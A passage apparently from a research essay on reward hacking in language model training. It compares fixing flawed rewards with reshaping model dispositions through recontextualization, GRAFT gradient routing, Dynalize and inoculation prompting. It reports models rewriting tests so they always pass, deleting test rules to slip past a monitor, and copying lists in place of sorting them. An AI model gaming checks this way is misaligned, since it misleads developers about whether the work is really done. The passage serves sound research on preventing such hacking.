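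The lasting effects of recontextualization are harder to judge. The developer has to keep swapping prompts for as long as the reward stays flawed. The remaining hacks may also be worse than usual, since the model produced them despite an instruction not to. In ordinary inoculation, the permissive prompt helps cause the hack, so training can plausibly strengthen the link between them. Because the permissive prompt plays no part in causing the hack under recontextualization, the habit of hacking may be more likely to spread to ordinary conversations. An investigator would have to test for that habit both with and without the permissive prompt.

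### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that lets a model learn to hack and then removes the part that learned it. The developer freezes the original network and adds two small groups of new neurons to every layer, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to delete.

During training, both groups are active, and a monitor looks for hacks. When it flags an answer, training updates only the group that the developer will delete afterwards. Other answers update both groups. In a separate environment without loopholes, the model also trains with the deletable group switched off, so that it can still function after the deletion.

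The monitor never affects the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding its hacks. Unlike the two standard repairs, GRAFT leaves the reward and the starting tendency unchanged and controls where the resulting disposition forms.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the *Countdown-Code* environment. Their monitor could detect only one kind of hack, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. Penalizing this hack eliminated it, but the model learned to remove a rule from the test instead and did so in about 26 percent of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion. Afterwards, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6 percent, below the starting model's 4.7 percent. Its success rate on puzzles without a loophole was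 about 16 percentage points higher than at the start.

The undetected hacks also disappeared in this experiment. They seem never to have taken hold, because the model was already earning full reward from the hack that the monitor could see. Other settings may not offer the same protection. In a toy environment where a very small model did addition, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the GRAFT-trained model hacking about 60 percent of the time.

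GRAFT has other drawbacks. In six toy environments, it reduced hacking more than any other method tested, but it often did worse than penalties at teaching the intended task. The model may learn some useful skills in the deletable group and lose them when that group is deleted. When Ward and colleagues allowed hacks on only half of the *Countdown-Code* prompts, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT and didn't need a monitor during training. GRAFT also leaves the flawed reward in place, so later training without GRAFT could teach the same hack again.

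### When the reward favours hacking too strongly

In one of the toy environments, the model had to sort a list of numbers. The flawed reward also gave credit for copying the list in its original order, which is much easier. Copying earned no credit on half of the prompts. In the main version, those prompts included an instruction about the format of the answer, so the model could distinguish them from the others and learn to sort on them, even if it copied on the rest.

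In a harder version, Ward and colleagues removed the instruction. The only remaining difference between prompts was that the largest number came first when copying wasn't rewarded. The model copied the list on every prompt regardless and never learned to sort.

GRAFT could not help because it preserves good behaviour and deletes bad behaviour, and here the model had no good behaviour to preserve. Penalties did slightly better because they reduced the reward for copying, which strengthened the incentive to try sorting. Ward and colleagues note that fully repairing the reward, so that copying earns no credit, would solve the problem.

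The same limit probably applies to any repair that leaves the reward unchanged. A developer can check for it by looking at the answers the model produces during training. If almost none of them are honest attempts, no method of choosing what to learn from them will teach the intended task.

### Reward first or disposition first?

Repairing the reward first makes the most sense when the developer knows what the flaw is and can fix it. A patched test script needs no monitor or special prompt, and it protects any model later trained with it. The patch also helps the model learn the intended task, which hacking can prevent. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the two models that learned to hack without any remedy ended up solving fewer than 2 percent of their LeetCode problems. If the reward stays flawed, every further step of training may also work against a repair to the model's disposition.

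One reason to shape the disposition is that finding every flaw in a reward is hard. Anthropic's post on inoculation prompting argues that better oversight can be difficult or expensive, so developers should also try to control what models learn from flawed data. Ward and colleagues consider a perfect reward function impossible in practice. If they are right, p is rarely close to zero, and each reward repair protects only until another flaw appears. Correcting one bias in a reward can also push the model towards another that nobody is measuring.

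A developer can partly address this by repairing the reward throughout training. Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, looks for new exploits during training and adds penalties for them. In counselling and creative writing, it let training continue longer before quality suffered and produced better responses than the reward model alone. But it can penalize an exploit only after the model has begun to use it, and it needs a judge to check every response, which makes training more expensive.

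On present evidence, developers should usually fix the reward first. The experimental evidence that a sound reward prevents hacking is clearer and more consistent than the evidence that a better disposition does. The break-even calculation doesn't change this, because it depends on a lasting repair to the model's tendency, which nobody can yet guarantee. The order should change when the reward comes from human preferences or a reward model that the developer can't reliably fix, or when other people will later train the model under rewards the developer doesn't control.

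### When is it worth doing both?

If either cause alone would produce the failure, the developer has to do both or accept the failure. If the failure needs both causes, the second repair is a form of insurance. In the first invented table, these are the expected failure rates in percent, assuming that the tendency repair lasts:

| Repair | No chance of a new flaw | One chance in seven | One chance in two |
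|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Tendency only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

For a developer who has already repaired the reward, repairing the tendency as well lowers the expected failure rate by:

(0.05 + 0.35p) − (0.01 + 0.09p) = 0.04 + 0.26p

The 0.26 is the interaction between the two faults, which made it impossible to separate their shares of the blame. It also affects repair, because the more strongly two faults combine, the more a developer who has removed one gains by removing the other before the first can return.

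Whether the tendency repair is worthwhile depends on how bad the failure is. Suppose the repair makes the model fail at 5 in every 100 tasks that it would otherwise have completed. If there is no chance of a new flaw, the repair prevents only 4 failures per 100 tasks, which isn't enough if those failures are no worse than unfinished work. If the chance of a new flaw is one in two, it prevents 17. If the failure is something like framing a colleague for a crime, preventing even 4 easily justifies leaving 5 tasks unfinished.

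Some repairs conflict. If an inoculation prompt asks the model to hack while the reward penalizes hacking, the model loses reward for following its instructions. Other repairs can be combined. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some to penalize hacks and others to route what the model learns from those hacks. The monitors that are hardest to fool would suit penalties best, since a model gains nothing by fooling a monitor that doesn't affect its reward.
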